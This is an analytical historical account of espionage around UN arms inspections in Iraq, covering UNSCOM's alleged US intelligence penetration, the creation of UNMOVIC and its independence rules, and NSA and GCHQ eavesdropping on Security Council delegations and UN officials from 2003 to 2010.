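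The engineer told UNSCOM so little about his work that he clashed repeatedly with its director of operations, Colonel James Moore of the US Air Force. Washington eventually recalled Moore. Gellman gave no official reason for the recall but clearly implied a connection. Duelfer liked that UNSCOM could quickly send loaned staff home, but Moore's case suggests that a government can also withdraw an officer who asks awkward questions.

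Washington decided not to tell Ekeus or, later, Butler. According to Gellman's sources, the CIA did tell Duelfer, the American deputy to both men, so that he could help keep headquarters staff from interfering. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls.

In October 2000, the Yale interviewer asked Duelfer whether national intelligence agencies had placed spies in UNSCOM. Duelfer replied that "the flow is the other way," because UNSCOM made the requests. He said that governments were not inserting people into the staff, apart from one or two political exceptions late on. Neither he nor the interviewer mentioned the antennas. His answer is compatible with Gellman's account, because a government that is asked for a radio engineer can send one who works for its intelligence services.

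### Why Washington kept the operation from UNSCOM

The United States already received recordings from the approved scanner operation, but it wanted a second source. An American official told Gellman that the intelligence agencies had been "very concerned about protecting our independence of access" to Iraqi military communications. They did not want to depend on a multinational body that might change how it worked. The worry was sensible from their point of view, because Ekeus could have ended the scanner missions at any time and would have had no reason to approve the interception of ordinary army traffic.

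Officials also said they had considered the danger of discrediting an international arms control system. They went ahead because they thought the stakes in the conflict with Iraq were very high and the chance of discovery very low. They were wrong about the chance of discovery. They also put people at risk without consulting them, including inspectors whom Iraq already accused of spying.

Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, would neither confirm nor deny the operation, but he rejected the idea that it could harm arms control elsewhere. He said Iraq was unique because other arms control arrangements are voluntary. Iraq had indeed lost a war and had little choice, but the IAEA also leaves cameras at nuclear sites in states that have joined treaties freely, and those states could reasonably wonder what else the equipment does.

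### Transmissions that others noticed

Some of UNSCOM's technical staff detected burst transmissions from the ground when American U-2 aircraft flew over, but could not identify the source. A burst transmission compresses stored material into a very short signal, which is hard to notice or trace. The timing suggests that hidden equipment was sending its recordings to the aircraft, though Gellman did not say so.

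If these were the U-2 flights made for UNSCOM, the operation also endangered the pilots. In Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (2000), Ekeus explained that the pilots were formally under UNSCOM's command, and he thought Iraq would otherwise have hanged a captured American pilot as a spy. UNSCOM told Iraq in advance when and where each flight would enter the country. Using such a flight to collect stolen military signals would have given Iraq a real reason to call the pilot a spy.

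An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed encrypted transmissions, and told Tehran he suspected the Americans of running a signals intelligence operation from the UN's headquarters in the city. Britain intercepted his message, and in May 1997 its signals intelligence service, GCHQ, asked the NSA for an explanation. The NSA gave none, and an American official told Gellman, "We don't tell the British everything."

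The scanner operation does not readily explain these signals, because couriers carried its recordings out of Iraq until the satellite link came in March 1998. However, Duelfer said that UNSCOM regularly used encrypted telephones and faxes between Baghdad, Bahrain and New York, and an Iranian agent might have mistaken this routine traffic for something else. The bursts during U-2 flights are better evidence, because UNSCOM's own technicians could not explain them.

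### Doubts about the report

Gellman relied on US government employees who would not be named and on classified documents that readers could not check. No American official publicly confirmed his account. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quoted White House spokesman David Leavy as saying that everything the United States did was meant to support UNSCOM. Leavy refused to comment on whether information had been withheld from UNSCOM.

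Ekeus raised the most specific objection. "I think it can't be true," he told Gellman. The relay stations stood in the open, in Iraqi hands, and Iraqi counterintelligence agents kept taking them apart. They would have noticed any part not needed to send video to Baghdad. Duelfer tells a story that confirms how closely Iraqi officials watched the installation of cameras. UNSCOM wanted to film the entrance of one facility and proposed a telephoto lens because the camera's cable could not reach that far. The Iraqis objected that the camera would then film outside the facility, and offered to move the wall and gate up to the camera instead.

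The objection has some force, but a relay station needs antennas anyway, and a skilled designer could have made an extra one look like part of it. Iraqi agents who found one might also have kept quiet to feed the Americans false messages. Ekeus was a diplomat, not a radio engineer. The story also implied that his American partners had deceived him for much of his time in charge.

Iraq had another chance to find the antennas after UNSCOM left in December 1998. The cameras stopped working then, and by August 2000 Iraq had dismantled the system. A hidden American antenna would have been excellent propaganda, yet none of these accounts mentions Iraq displaying one. Gellman's sources said the Americans had abandoned the eavesdropping equipment before UNSCOM left. The Americans may have removed it, but Gellman did not say so.

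The US government's behaviour makes the report more credible. On 7 January a senior official had told reporters, "Everyone we put on UNSCOM worked for UNSCOM." As late as 23 February a State Department spokesman called charges of American espionage inside UNSCOM "unfathomable" except as help for Iraqi propaganda. But spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department would not repeat a categorical denial when Gellman put the new allegations to them. The government also asked the Post to withhold the names of the engineer and the two CIA technicians, which it would have had little reason to do if the men had been ordinary technicians. Gellman's January reporting had also proved right within two days.

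Annan, Butler and Ekeus all denied knowing of the operation, which is consistent with Washington having hidden it from them. Butler publicly declined to comment on unproven claims. Close associates said he was privately distressed and felt that, if the story was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". His reaction shows that he found the story credible, but he had no information of his own to add.

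Ekeus's later remarks were less dismissive. In April 2000 he told the Yale interviewer that he did not know whether reports of an undercover operation in UNSCOM were true, but called it "stupid beyond belief" if it had happened. He placed it mainly in Butler's time, but the maintenance visits Gellman described took place in Ekeus's own, so he may have had a different operation in mind. According to Musings on Iraq (2018), a history blog, Ekeus later told Swedish Radio that the United States had used the inspections to spy on Iraqi security forces and look for Saddam Hussein.

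The best-supported part of Gellman's account is that intelligence officers worked among the camera technicians. The hidden antennas probably existed, since the officials explained why they wanted them, but there is no physical evidence. By 2002, as the media watchdog FAIR complained, American newspapers were describing the spying in general as an Iraqi accusation, although their own reporters had presented it as fact three years earlier.

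### The claim that an inspection served a coup

The engineer's last reported visit was in June 1996, the month of the failed coup against Saddam Hussein. Gellman did not connect the antennas with the plot. But CBS News reported that Ritter claimed in a forthcoming book that the team carrying out an inspection that month, which included nine members supplied by the CIA, might have orchestrated the coup attempt.

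Musings on Iraq describes the alleged plan. The inspectors would demand entry to Republican Guard sites, and Iraq would refuse. The United States would use the refusal to justify an air strike on Baghdad, and Republican Guard officers would then overthrow Saddam Hussein. These officers included sons of Abdullah al-Shawani, a former general who was working with the CIA and had ties to the Iraqi National Accord, an opposition group. According to this account, CIA officers on the inspection team told the plotters that the coup would go ahead in June.

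The coup attempt itself is well attested. Vest and Madsen summarised reporting by the journalists Andrew and Patrick Cockburn, who wrote that Iraqi counterintelligence had identified most of the plotters in advance. Months earlier, it had captured an encrypted satellite device that the CIA had given the plotters. The Iraqis used the device to tell the CIA's team in Jordan that they had arrested everyone and that the team "might as well pack up and go home".

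Duelfer's account supports the claim about the air strike by showing that the crisis and the threat of force were real. Iraqi forces blocked the June inspection at about three sites belonging to the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization. The Security Council condemned Iraq on 12 June, while American diplomats sought other governments' support for a heavy attack if Iraq did not give way.

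But UNSCOM had its own reasons for the inspection. Duelfer said that UNSCOM had learned from an earlier inspection, in March, that these security services were moving forbidden material. Smidovich, Ritter's Russian colleague, led both inspections and had been the driving force behind the plan since the autumn of 1995. UNSCOM had planned the first for November 1995 but cancelled it because Washington was slow to provide the help it had promised. That delay does not suggest that the Americans designed the inspections to trigger a coup, though the CIA could have added its own plan later.

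The Council then sent Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman, to Baghdad, where he ended the crisis by agreeing with Tariq Aziz on procedures for inspecting sensitive sites. Duelfer thought this deal destroyed the Council's last consensus on using force. If the plotters needed an air strike, the deal had helped to remove the justification for it.

Leavy told reporters that no intelligence "gathered to support UNSCOM" had been used to change the Iraqi regime. This denial does not cover intelligence gathered without UNSCOM's knowledge, or the use of an inspection to provoke a crisis. Ritter's evidence is also limited, since he had admitted that he had no direct proof that the nine did anything except UNSCOM's work. In Democracy Now!'s *Scott Ritter on the Untold Story of the Intelligence Conspiracy*, an interview about a later book, he argued that American policy since 1991 had aimed at regime change rather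 than disarmament. That would give the CIA a motive, but it does not show that anyone on the team was in touch with the plotters. Musings on Iraq states as fact that they were in touch, but it lists an article by Ritter among its sources, so it does not independently confirm his claim.

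## The end of UNSCOM and the stricter rules of its successor

UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq on 16 December 1998, the day the American and British air strikes began, and never went back. The press reports of spying appeared three weeks later. Arms Control Today wrote at the time that these reports might have fatally undermined UNSCOM's credibility, but the commission was already in serious trouble.

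### The last months

Iraq had banned inspections by UNSCOM and the IAEA on 5 August 1998, and monitoring on 31 October. It backed down in mid-November under the threat of air strikes. A month later Butler told the Security Council that Iraq was still not cooperating fully, and the United States and Britain used his report to justify the bombing. They acted before the Council could discuss the report and without its authorisation, as Ritter pointed out in *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* (2000).

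After the strikes, Iraq said it would not discuss the return of monitors until the UN lifted the economic sanctions. The Council could not agree on a reply. The United States and Britain insisted that Iraq disarm fully first, while Russia, France and China wanted to lift the sanctions and rely on monitoring to prevent rearmament. On 30 January 1999 the Council handed the problem to three panels, all chaired by Celso Amorim, a Brazilian ambassador. Five days later Butler announced that he would not seek another term when his ended in June.

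### The Amorim panel

The panel on disarmament had twenty members, including Duelfer and Smidovich. Most came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, so they were likely to judge UNSCOM kindly, but they had figures to support their view. *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) reported that UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles Iraq had imported, and had supervised or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. The panel concluded that most of Iraq's banned weapons programmes were gone, but it saw large gaps in Iraq's account of its biological weapons. It also mentioned a possible "point of impasse", because the investigations had found less and less in recent years.

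Many of the panel's recommendations correspond closely to the methods the newspapers had just described. The panel wanted the commission to employ more of its inspectors directly, use fewer people paid by governments, and bind everyone with an enforceable contract. It called for specifications for all monitoring equipment installed in Iraq, down to the power units, and for qualified people to maintain it. The panel also wanted the commission to choose and buy new technology independently, improve its own scientific analysis, and be able to draw its own conclusions from aerial and satellite pictures.

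The panel also endorsed the one-way rule for intelligence, but added that inspectors might need to talk to their sources to clarify a point. The journal Disarmament Diplomacy read this passage as an allusion to the reports of American spying. Two days after the panel finished, Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, nonetheless welcomed its support for intrusive monitoring.

### Resolution 1284

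The Council took almost nine more months to agree on a new inspectorate. On 17 December 1999 it adopted a British draft, Resolution 1284, by eleven votes to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining. The resolution replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which took over UNSCOM's archives and rights of access.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1284* (1999) treated UNMOVIC's staff as international civil servants subject to Article 100 of the UN Charter, and made Iraq liable for the full cost of inspections. The Council intended to suspend the sanctions for renewable periods of 120 days if Iraq cooperated "in all respects" for 120 days once monitoring was fully working. In the 1991 ceasefire resolution, the Council had offered to lift the sanctions, and Ritter thought the weaker offer gave Iraq less reason to cooperate.

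The United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* summarises the debate, including members' explanations of UNSCOM's failure. China's Qin Huasun called UNSCOM "infamous" and said that under Butler it had misled the Council, brought chemical agents into Baghdad without permission and decided on its own to withdraw. Malaysia's Hasmy Agam believed that UNSCOM would still be working in Iraq if not for the report that triggered the bombing. France's Alain Dejammet traced the crisis to Iraq's refusal to cooperate in the summer of 1998. The summary does not record any of the three mentioning espionage, though Qin's charge that UNSCOM had acted without authorisation may have covered it.

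### What ended UNSCOM

Iraq had obstructed inspectors since 1991 by hiding weapons and documents, and its bans of August and October 1998 came months before newspapers disclosed any spying. Iraqi officials had suspected UNSCOM of spying long before those reports, with some reason, and the suspicion may have hardened their attitude. But Iraq also shut out the IAEA, although the press reports of early 1999 concerned UNSCOM. It then refused to admit UNMOVIC for almost three years, despite the new rules. Its main demand throughout was an end to the sanctions.

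The bombing made matters worse because it linked an UNSCOM report to an attack the Council had not approved. Ritter thought the inspections were over from that point. Hasmy's belief that UNSCOM would otherwise have survived is doubtful, since Iraq had already stopped UNSCOM's work twice in five months.

The disclosures damaged UNSCOM mainly at the UN in New York. Russia and China were already hostile to the commission, and anyone who defended it after January 1999 had to defend American conduct as well. The spying made it much harder to send the same commission back to Iraq, though it was not what had driven the inspectors out. It also explains the new staffing rules better than Iraqi obstruction does, since putting inspectors on the UN's payroll would not get them into sites that Iraq had blocked.

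### How UNMOVIC worked

Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had led the IAEA from 1981 to 1997, became UNMOVIC's chairman in March 2000 and submitted an organisational plan in April. *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan* (Rice, 2000) reports that Blix wanted to keep unannounced inspections but avoid embarrassing Iraq. The Security Council approved the plan within a week.

The plan, published by the United Nations (2000), made most of the staff UN employees. Experts on a government's payroll could join only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval. To fill out its inspection teams, UNMOVIC would keep a list of specialists it had trained and give them UN contracts when it called on them. UNSCOM staff still on government contracts had to compete for the new posts. In *U-N Iraq Arms Inspections*, a report for the American broadcaster Voice of America, Ardery (2000) explained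 the change as a response to Iraq's complaint that earlier inspectors had been spies.

UNMOVIC was funded from a small part of the revenue from Iraqi oil sold under the UN's oil-for-food programme, according to the UN's fact page *UNMOVIC*. It could therefore hire people and buy equipment instead of taking what governments offered. This probably did more for its independence than Article 100, which had also applied to the Soviet intelligence officers in the UN Secretariat.

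UNMOVIC had a technical division responsible for obtaining, installing and maintaining all equipment. UNSCOM had left this work to American technicians for its relay stations. The change reduced the risk of hidden devices but did not eliminate it, because the division could still obtain equipment from governments. Another unit interpreted aerial and satellite pictures, and a network of approved laboratories tested samples, so UNMOVIC had less need to send raw material to a national agency and wait for the results.

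Only Blix and the head of a small Office for Outside Information could receive intelligence from governments. The office head assessed each item critically and shared sensitive material only with Blix and the staff Blix named. Under UNSCOM, inspectors had dealt with their own governments, and Ritter had carried film to Israel.

Blix's plan required the flow of intelligence to be "one-way only", but let UNMOVIC ask for clarification and tell governments what would interest it. Those questions could reveal as much as UNSCOM's questions had revealed to Israel. Staffing rules also could not stop interception from outside, and press reports later alleged that intelligence services had bugged Blix.

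### The spying as an Iraqi allegation

Iraq dismissed UNMOVIC as a repackaged UNSCOM and kept it out until November 2002, when an American invasion looked likely. When the return of inspectors was in the news again, FAIR compared what three American newspapers had printed about the earlier spying in 1999 with what they printed about it in 2002.

On 7 January 1999 the New York Times reported on its front page that, according to American officials, American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. On 3 August 2002 it wrote that the UN had replaced UNSCOM after Saddam Hussein accused it of being an American spy operation, but did not say that the accusation had any basis. The Washington Post's story of 8 September 2002 also presented the charge as Iraq's and did not mention Gellman's reports in the same paper. A week later the Boston Globe explained that Iraq had called some inspectors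 spies because they stayed on their governments' payrolls, although in January 1999 the Globe itself had described an undercover operation to track Saddam Hussein.

FAIR was campaigning and asked its readers to write to the editors, but it dated its quotations so that anyone could look them up. The change in coverage mattered because the Bush administration had made the inspectors central to its case for war. Readers who thought Iraq had invented the spying would also have thought its distrust of inspectors was a pretext.

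### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

UNMOVIC's inspections began on 27 November 2002. The last took place on 17 March 2003, two days before the invasion, according to Blix's *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (2003). The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* counts 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new to inspectors.

Iraq opened almost every site promptly. UNMOVIC wrote in a quarterly report (United Nations, 2003) that its teams had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where they were going. Since Iraq had paid informants inside UNSCOM, this suggests that UNMOVIC kept its plans more secret, though a careful informant might have left no sign.

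Governments passed intelligence to UNMOVIC under the one-way rule, but the United States was slow to begin. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, UNMOVIC had already visited about 125 sites when US Secretary of State Colin Powell said that Washington had started to provide "significant intelligence" in the previous few days.

The Iraq Inquiry, a British public investigation of the war, reports that Britain drew on about 30 pieces of intelligence to give the inspectors leads on 19 sites. UNMOVIC visited seven of these, examined part of another and surveyed one more with ground-penetrating radar, but did not visit the other ten. Blix told the inquiry, according to Arab News, that his inspectors had checked around three dozen sites named by British and American intelligence.

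These leads produced very little. By January 2003 the inspectors had visited 13 sites that the two countries' agencies had identified as major "facilities of concern", and Associated Press' *Inspectors have covered CIA's sites of 'concern'* found no report of revived weapons work at any of them. After the war Blix told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that intelligence had led to only three finds, none related to weapons of mass destruction. An article published by the IAEA lists them as a stash of nuclear documents, rocket boosters and several empty chemical warheads.

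In February 2003 Blix had credited intelligence with just one discovery, the documents on enriching uranium by laser. The number depends on how much of a find one attributes to a tip, but it was small either way. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blix also thought that visits to the other sites had been useful. At some of them inspectors found conventional munitions, which showed that Iraq was moving ordinary weapons around the country. An intelligence agency could easily have mistaken these movements for the transport of banned weapons.

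Washington had several complaints. On 5 February 2003 Powell told the Security Council that Iraq was cleaning up sites before inspectors arrived, and Blix answered nine days later that the evidence could have another explanation. The press also reported suggestions that UNMOVIC was withholding evidence. In June Blix told Pomper and Kerr, in *Interview with Hans Blix*, that American diplomats and the national security adviser had supported him throughout, and that the hostile stories were "spins" from lower officials. He may have been tactful, since he also said that Washington had disliked the idea of merely containing Iraq and had run out of patience.

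Iraqi officials still occasionally called the inspectors spies, so UNMOVIC's rules had not convinced them otherwise. But they never denied UNMOVIC access, though they had often denied it to UNSCOM. Blix thought it helped that his teams avoided humiliating or provoking the Iraqis, but the army gathering on Iraq's borders was probably the stronger reason.

### The price of independence

Critics of strict independence argue that it deprives inspectors of expertise. Blix acknowledged in his plan that about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, taking their knowledge with them. The long break in inspections caused much of that loss, but the new rules also made it harder to borrow specialists in missiles or nerve agents, many of whom work for governments. Duelfer had sat on the panel that recommended fewer loaned staff, but he later defended their use.

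Ritter worried instead that UNMOVIC would fail because, like UNSCOM, it had to account for every last weapon. UNSCOM had been unable to prove that nothing was left, even after it had eliminated Iraq's ability to make the weapons. Although Ritter had run UNSCOM's investigation of Iraq's security services, he now favoured more restraint on intelligence. He advised Blix to resist pressure for aggressive inspections of presidential and security sites, because such visits had contributed little to disarmament and others had misused the information gathered there.

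The one-way rule may also have deprived UNMOVIC of useful intelligence, since governments have less reason to share what they know if they learn nothing in return. The United States sent its tips late, which is consistent with this, but it did send them, and Blix has blamed a lack of time for much that his inspectors left undone. The Amorim panel had expected trust to matter more than reciprocity, and wrote that governments would share more with an organisation they believed could keep secrets.

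UNMOVIC's defenders can point to its results. American and British intelligence agencies were convinced that Iraq still had banned weapons. Blix refused to draw that conclusion, and in June 2003 he told the Security Council that nobody should assume something exists "just because it is unaccounted for" (UN News, *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council*, 2003). By then the occupying powers had questioned large numbers of Iraqi scientists and officials and offered rewards for tips, without finding any stocks. An inspectorate staffed largely by people on those governments' payrolls would probably have found it harder to disagree with them.

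UNMOVIC was more cautious than the agencies, but it did not work out the truth before the war. In remarks published by the Carnegie Endowment (2004), Blix said that UNMOVIC still could not rule out hidden weapons in March 2003, and that he did not decide there were none until the end of May. He told Pomper and Kerr that UNMOVIC had come close to asserting that Iraq still had anthrax. Ritter was closer to the truth in June 2000, when he wrote that Iraq could not have meaningfully rebuilt any of its programmes. He based that judgement on what UNSCOM had learned over years of inspections, which supports the critics' point about lost experience.

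Blix also doubted that UNSCOM's closeness to intelligence agencies had uncovered many weapons. He told Pomper and Kerr that UNSCOM had hardly ever found anything Iraq had really concealed, and that it had destroyed the vast majority of the weapons by the end of 1994. The exchange with Israel and the scanner missions started after that, when there may have been little left to find, and led to no large stock of weapons.

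Nobody seems to have published a disclosure like Gellman's about UNMOVIC's staff or equipment. But UNMOVIC inspected Iraq for less than four months, and the antennas in UNSCOM's relay stations stayed secret for about three years.

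## Eavesdropping on UN delegations and headquarters, 2003 to 2013

American codebreakers were reading diplomats' cables about the UN before the UN existed. Davis and Isenberg (2003), in *The Long History of UN Espionage*, summarise Schlesinger's study of their role in its founding, *Cryptanalysis for Peacetime* (1995). US officials intercepted coded messages from foreign capitals to embassies in Washington, London and Paris, so they knew the negotiating positions of all 49 countries before delegates met in San Francisco in 1945 to draft the UN Charter. According to *Body of Secrets Quotes*, Goodreads' collection of passages from James Bamford's history of the NSA, the Americans also read the French delegation's messages during the conference. The French used the M-209 cipher machine, as did the US Army.

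The intercepts probably mattered less than Schlesinger thought. He concluded that they let the United States write the Charter mostly to its own design. According to van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter*, the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China had already agreed on the basics in 1944. Claremont Review of Books' *No Miracle in San Francisco* adds that the conference rules barred any amendment without those four powers' consent. The Americans would have got most of their Charter anyway, though it must have helped to know each objection in advance.

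The spying continued after the UN moved to New York. Davis and Isenberg recall that in 1975 the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry, revealed that the CIA had put a Russian-speaking lip-reader in a press booth above the Security Council chamber. He watched Soviet delegates whisper to each other during open meetings.

### The memo of 31 January 2003

In January 2003 the United States and Britain were seeking Security Council votes for a resolution that would support an invasion of Iraq. They needed nine of the fifteen votes and no veto. Spain and Bulgaria supported them. France, Russia, China, Germany and Syria opposed them or wanted to give the inspectors more time. The sponsors therefore needed five of the six remaining members: Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan.

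On 31 January, four days after Blix reported to the Council on Iraq's cooperation, Frank Koza, chief of staff of the NSA's Regional Targets section, sent an email to colleagues at the agency. McCullagh (2003) circulated the text on a mailing list with its header, which marks the message top secret and of high importance. Koza wrote that the agency was "mounting a surge" against the members of the Council. The version quoted by CBS News exempts the United States and Britain, "of course". He wanted to know how members were reacting to the debate, how they planned to vote and whom they depended on. The aim was to give American policymakers "an edge" and to prevent surprises, according to a passage quoted in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Top Secret Document Reveals U.S. Spying on U.N. Delegates*.

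In the memo, Koza named Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Bulgaria and Guinea as targets and asked for extra attention to Pakistan. Many reports gave a different list. CBS News and the Observer's own story, as the South African Mail & Guardian reprinted it, have Mexico in place of Bulgaria. The reporters had apparently listed the six undecided governments instead of the ones Koza named. Koza wrote of an effort to "revive/create" coverage, which suggests that the NSA was not already listening to these delegations, or not well enough. If so, it may have left Mexico out because it already had the coverage it needed of the Mexican delegation, but this is a guess.

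Koza also wanted his colleagues to watch countries outside the Council. According to the security news site OODA Loop, he mentioned their domestic communications as well as those about the UN, in case they contained anything useful about the Council's deliberations. A government with no vote on Iraq could still become a target because its diplomats talked to those of Council members.

### Katharine Gun and the Observer

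The memo also went to GCHQ, a friendly foreign agency in Britain. Katharine Gun, a translator there, gave a copy to a friend, and through that friend it reached the Observer, a British Sunday newspaper. She later said she had hoped to prevent a war she considered illegal. The paper published the memo on 2 March 2003, while the Council was still arguing about the resolution.

Some readers suspected that the memo was forged. *U.S. SPYING ON U.N.?* (2003), an item on a military news site, reported that the Drudge Report, an American news site, had objected that no US official would use the British spelling "favourable". The Observer replied that it had changed the spelling for its British readers. It had also misspelt Koza's name at first, but it had confirmed that he held a senior post in Regional Targets. The US government would neither confirm nor deny that the memo was authentic.

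The British government's decision to prosecute Gun settled whether the email was genuine, because prosecutors were unlikely to charge her over a forgery. She had told her manager within days that she was the source, and GCHQ later dismissed her. In November 2003 prosecutors charged her under the Official Secrets Act. Gun admitted the leak but pleaded not guilty. Her lawyers planned to argue that she had acted out of necessity, to save lives in an unlawful war, and they asked to see the government's legal advice on the invasion.

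The case collapsed on 25 February 2004, when the prosecution told the court it would offer no evidence. It said there was no longer a realistic prospect of conviction but did not explain why. Gun's supporters believed the government feared having to disclose the legal advice. The Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, denied this in Parliament. Because there was no trial, no court examined what GCHQ had done in response to Koza's request.

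The evidence that the surge was planned is stronger than the evidence about who ordered it. The Observer said it understood that the request came from Condoleezza Rice, President Bush's national security adviser. Scoop's *Rice Authorized National Security Agency To Spy On UN Security Council* stated this as fact, but the memo does not mention her. The memo also does not prove that the NSA intercepted the communications of every delegation on the list, because it records an order and not the results.

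### Did the eavesdropping change a vote?

The resolution that Koza had in mind never came to a vote, so the eavesdropping cannot have changed the result. The United States, Britain and Spain gave up their draft on 17 March 2003, when it was clear that they did not have nine votes and that France would use its veto. The invasion began three days later. The sponsors may have learned from good intelligence that they were going to lose, but it did not win over the governments they needed.

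The eavesdropping may, however, have helped to stop a compromise. Adolfo Aguilar Zinser, who was Mexico's ambassador to the UN at the time, said in 2004 that diplomats from the undecided countries had met in private to draft a proposal giving the inspectors more time. Early the next morning, an American diplomat phoned him to say that the text was unacceptable. Aguilar Zinser believed that only someone who had listened to the meeting could have known what was in the text. But a participant could also have told the Americans, as often happens in diplomacy, and he had no way to rule that out. The compromise would have struggled even without American pressure, because Washington had already decided how long it would wait.

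Six days after the leak, Davis and Isenberg noted that it had upset several undecided delegations and that Chile in particular had complained loudly. Chile already had reasons to distrust the American case for war, and being spied on by a government that was asking for its support cannot have made it more willing to help.

The NSA made a stronger claim for interception in a document leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency. According to *Codename ‘Apalachee’*, a Der Spiegel article (Poitras, Rosenbach and Stark, 2013), the NSA said its work had been a key influence on American negotiating tactics at the UN over the Iraq war. Before the Security Council voted, the agency had used intercepted conversations to tell the State Department with a high degree of certainty that a majority was secure. The article does not say which resolution this was. It cannot have been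 the draft of March 2003. It could have been Resolution 1441, which sent the inspectors back in November 2002, or a resolution on the occupation in May 2003, both of which passed with no votes against. In either case the NSA predicted the majority correctly, but that does not show that interception changed any votes. The NSA also had reason to exaggerate its own success.

The best-documented case concerns the Iran sanctions resolution that the Security Council adopted in June 2010. The journalist Glenn Greenwald published NSA documents about it in *No Place to Hide* (2014). Susan Rice, the American ambassador to the UN, had asked the agency to help her find out how other members would vote. The NSA already had legal authority to monitor some of them, and quickly obtained it for Bosnia, Gabon, Nigeria and Uganda. Rice praised the results, saying they had shown her other ambassadors' limits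 and when they were telling the truth about their positions.

Twelve members voted for the sanctions, including all four of the countries the NSA had added. Without those four, the resolution would have had eight votes, one short of the nine it needed. The result does not show that interception changed any of their votes, because the United States was also lobbying them openly and they had their own reasons to vote as they did. But a negotiator who knows what each government will accept can make smaller concessions and spend her time on undecided delegations. Interception probably affects the terms of a resolution more often than its passage, and those effects are almost impossible to see from outside.

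### Clare Short's claim about Kofi Annan

On 26 February 2004, the day after Gun's case collapsed, Clare Short told BBC radio that British agencies had spied on Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General. Short had been Britain's minister for international development until she resigned in May 2003. She said she had read transcripts of Annan's conversations from the months before the war, and remembered thinking, while talking to him, that their conversation would be transcribed too.

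Tony Blair, the British prime minister, called Short's remarks irresponsible. He refused to say whether they were true, but insisted that Britain's intelligence services acted within domestic and international law. The head of the civil service then warned her in a letter not to give more interviews about intelligence, and she read parts of it on television.

Short's claim is stronger than most of what officials have said about spying at the UN, because she described documents she had seen in a job that entitled her to see them. Blair did not accuse her of inventing them. But she was a bitter opponent of his by then, and she produced no transcript. It is unclear how the conversations were recorded. If they were telephone calls, an agency could have tapped the person at the other end instead of placing a microphone in Annan's office. That person was perhaps an African president whose telephone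 GCHQ was monitoring for other reasons. The 1946 Convention's legal protection is weakest against this kind of interception.

Der Spiegel overstated the evidence in 2013 when it wrote that the NSA's own documents had confirmed Short's statement for the first time. The document that Poitras and colleagues describe concerns conversations that the American agency intercepted and that helped the Americans predict a vote. Short was talking about a British operation, and the article does not say that Annan took part in the conversations. The document does make her claim more plausible, because it shows that Britain's closest intelligence partner was listening to UN diplomacy over Iraq.

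Two former UN officials gave similar accounts. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, Annan's predecessor, recalled being warned on his first day that his office and home were bugged. Butler, who had led UNSCOM, said that several permanent members of the Security Council had monitored his calls and that he went for walks in Central Park when he needed a private conversation. Neither produced evidence, though Butler's account is interesting because he had denied in 1999 that UNSCOM had spied for anyone.

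Fred Eckhard, Annan's spokesman, said that spying on the Secretary-General would be illegal and that Annan wanted it to stop if it was happening. He added that the UN already took technical precautions and would now step them up. Annan was cautious and made no formal accusation against Britain. Five years earlier, he had also avoided a direct clash with a permanent member over the reports about UNSCOM.

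In December 2004 the UN confirmed that workers renovating a meeting room at its Geneva headquarters had found a sophisticated listening device. The UN did not say who had put it there. Many states had the means and the motive, so the discovery shows only that the danger of eavesdropping was real and that routine searches had missed the device.

### What Hans Blix suspected

Blix said in February 2004 that he suspected someone had bugged his office and home in New York before the war. He had noticed trouble with his telephone at home, but admitted the cause might have been trivial. He had the premises searched, and the searchers found nothing. He was annoyed because he would have expected spying from the Iraqis, but not from governments that were supposed to be on his side.

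Blix's one better piece of evidence came about two weeks before the invasion, when John Wolf, an American assistant secretary of state, brought him photographs of an Iraqi drone and a cluster bomb. Blix recognised them from UNMOVIC's files. Wolf would not say how he had got them. Blix thought a member of his staff might have handed them over, or someone might have broken into the fax line UNMOVIC regarded as secure.

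The photographs are stronger evidence of penetration than a faulty telephone, because Blix saw them himself and the Americans should not have had them. They also raise doubt about UNMOVIC's record, because a leak by a staff member is one of the two most likely explanations. If the Americans got the photographs through the fax instead, the new rules on staff and equipment had worked, but the Americans had bypassed them.

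Showing Blix the pictures was an odd use of secret information, since it revealed to him that his files were not safe. Wolf was trying to persuade him that UNMOVIC was playing down evidence against Iraq, with very little time left before the war, and may have judged that this mattered more than secrecy. The Americans were later also accused of tapping the telephone of Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA.

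### The State Department's list of July 2009

On 28 November 2010, WikiLeaks and several newspapers began to release leaked American diplomatic cables. One of them, sent under Secretary of State Hillary Clinton's name on 31 July 2009, listed what the US government wanted to know about the UN. Its opening paragraphs, which Scoop published, describe it as a directive for collecting human intelligence, meaning intelligence gathered from people. It replaced a 2004 directive, so the practice predated the Obama administration.

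Much of the list was ordinary diplomatic work, such as learning other delegations' views on matters before the UN, but collecting the personal and technical data was not. According to Inter Press Service, the directive covered the credit card and frequent-flyer numbers of UN personnel, and biometric information (physical data that can identify a person, such as fingerprints) on the ambassadors of the Security Council's permanent members. The Colombo Telegraph, quoting the Guardian, says it also covered under-secretaries, the heads of specialised agencies and their chief advisers.

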